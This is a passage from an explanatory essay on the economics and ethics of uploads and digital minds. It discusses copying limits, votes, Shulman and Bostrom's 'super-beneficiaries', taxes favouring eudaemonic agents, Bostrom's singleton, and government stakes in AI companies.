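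In practice, a shortage of computers would slow copying. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect an equal payment to fall towards the running cost of a digital mind. That may be far below the living costs of a human, in which case the payment would support uploads but not people.

Human families could do something similar, though very slowly. Trammell and Patel note that if governments permanently limited inequality, the future might belong to whoever had the most children. If one group grew 2 percent a year faster than everyone else, its size relative to the rest would increase a thousandfold in about 350 years.

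Shulman and Bostrom think limits on copying uploads need not be discriminatory. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, they think most societies would restrict that too. Parents might have to deposit enough money to support each child, or obtain one of a limited number of permits. Bostrom and colleagues would also allow some copies without a deposit, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy.

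Elections would need protection too, since a candidate could win by making a million copies of a supporter. One solution is for an upload and its copies to share one vote. Hanson has suggested giving more votes to minds that run faster, so that nobody gains by making many slow, cheap copies. But this would favour those who can afford fast hardware.

These rules would also have to cover minds that support themselves, because unlimited copying lowers wages even if nobody claims a payment. If just one country adopted the rules, it would only encourage uploads to make their copies elsewhere.

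### Would digital minds have a better claim?

Korinek and Lockwood's harvest model counts only human welfare. If AIs are conscious, leaving them out needs a justification. Shulman and Bostrom argue that some digital minds could have stronger claims to resources than humans do. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans and so experience more each year, or feel pleasure without the boredom that soon dulls it in humans.

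Digital workers might also have greater needs. Employers could routinely delete them and replace them with newer versions, so that adult minds capable of long lives died after a few days. Anyone who thinks dying young is unfair would have a strong reason to spend resources on extending those lives.

A utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being would give such minds everything once they existed, and let humanity die out if it was no longer useful. Few people accept this, but Shulman and Bostrom show that more ordinary principles also put humans at risk. If conscious uploads have equal rights to receive welfare payments, vote and have children, they could soon outvote humans and use up the money that keeps humans alive.

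One way to avoid the problem is never to create such minds. Some philosophers hold that morality is about making people happy rather than creating more happy people, so nobody has a duty to bring super-beneficiaries into existence. Taken strictly, however, this view also implies that nobody has a moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, and it doesn't help once the minds exist.

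Another option is to defend special treatment for humans. States already give much more to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners, and people willingly pay to protect small groups with expensive needs, such as disabled people and white rhinos. But people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression and cruelty to animals. An appeal to community ties might not favour humans, because someone may feel closer to an AI they work with every day than to a stranger on another continent.

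Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives 99.99 percent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because the economy would be so large.

But a hundredth of one percent of today's output is only $12 billion, or $1.50 per person per year. That share would equal today's entire output only after the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Until then, humans would need a much larger share, and the agreement would have to let that share fall gradually, but never to zero.

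The agreement would also have to hold after digital minds had become the vast majority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating minds that live well and want to uphold the agreement. They see an ethical problem with designing someone to consent, since many people would object to parents who genetically engineered a child to be obedient. Still, humans would be safer with minds that sincerely supported the agreement than with minds that merely tolerated it.

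### One power to enforce the rules

Payments to humans would not stop competition from favouring minds without worthwhile lives. Bostrom proposes to change which minds competition favours by taxing uploaded minds that outsource their mental functions and subsidising eudaemonic agents, which are conscious and do more than compete.

Suppose an upload that outsources produces 100 units and a eudaemonic one produces 90. A tax of 5 on the first and a subsidy of 5 for the second leave both with 95, so neither has an advantage. Bostrom prefers this to a ban because uploads could still outsource where it is most productive, which in this example means wherever it adds more than 10 units. Agents without worthwhile lives could still be useful to everyone else, and the rules would have to restrain only those that threatened to crowd out eudaemonic agents.

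People who value the survival of eudaemonic agents could pay for it voluntarily, but Bostrom expects them to pay too little because it is a public good. Everyone who values it benefits, whether or not they contributed. Suppose a million people each value it at $100, and each $10 donation raises the chance that the agents survive by one in a million. A donation is then worth $100 to the group but only a hundredth of a cent to the donor, so no selfish person would give anything. A compulsory $10 tax on everyone would leave each person $90 better off.

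A country that adopted Bostrom's policy alone would produce less than its rivals. If it grew 9.5 percent a year while they grew 10 percent, the ratio of their output to its output would increase 1.6 times in a century and about 95 times in a thousand years. It might abandon the policy long before that, because its leaders could foresee falling behind. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in this way. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the top, able to prevent competition below it. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, an alliance of leading powers or a moral code that enforced itself.

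He may be too quick to rule out everything else. A country that could defend itself with few resources could fall far behind its rivals and still keep its policies, as the Andaman Islanders, protected by the sea, kept their way of life. But this would protect eudaemonic agents only where they already lived, and the rivals would take all unclaimed resources.

Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could become a permanent, global, oppressive regime. People can now sometimes escape a bad government by moving abroad, and other states can resist it. Under a singleton, there would be nowhere to go, and automated surveillance could prevent a revolt. Bostrom therefore treats whether anyone should promote a singleton now as a separate question.

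Power can also become concentrated within a single country. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* reports that the bill would give the American government voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners. A commission of seven people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and could block company decisions. This could stop a company from doing something dangerous, but a president who controlled the commission would have influence over both the most powerful AI systems and the payments that citizens lived on.

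Governments could reduce that danger by giving shares directly to citizens, which Korinek and Lockwood discuss as Universal Basic Capital. Rulers would then have to take the shares away before they could stop the income. But some people would sell their shares or lose them in bad investments unless the law prevented it.

Countries could also try to do without a singleton by signing a treaty that covers only tax rates and copying. Even that would require intrusive inspections, because one hidden data centre could hold more uploads than a large country has people.
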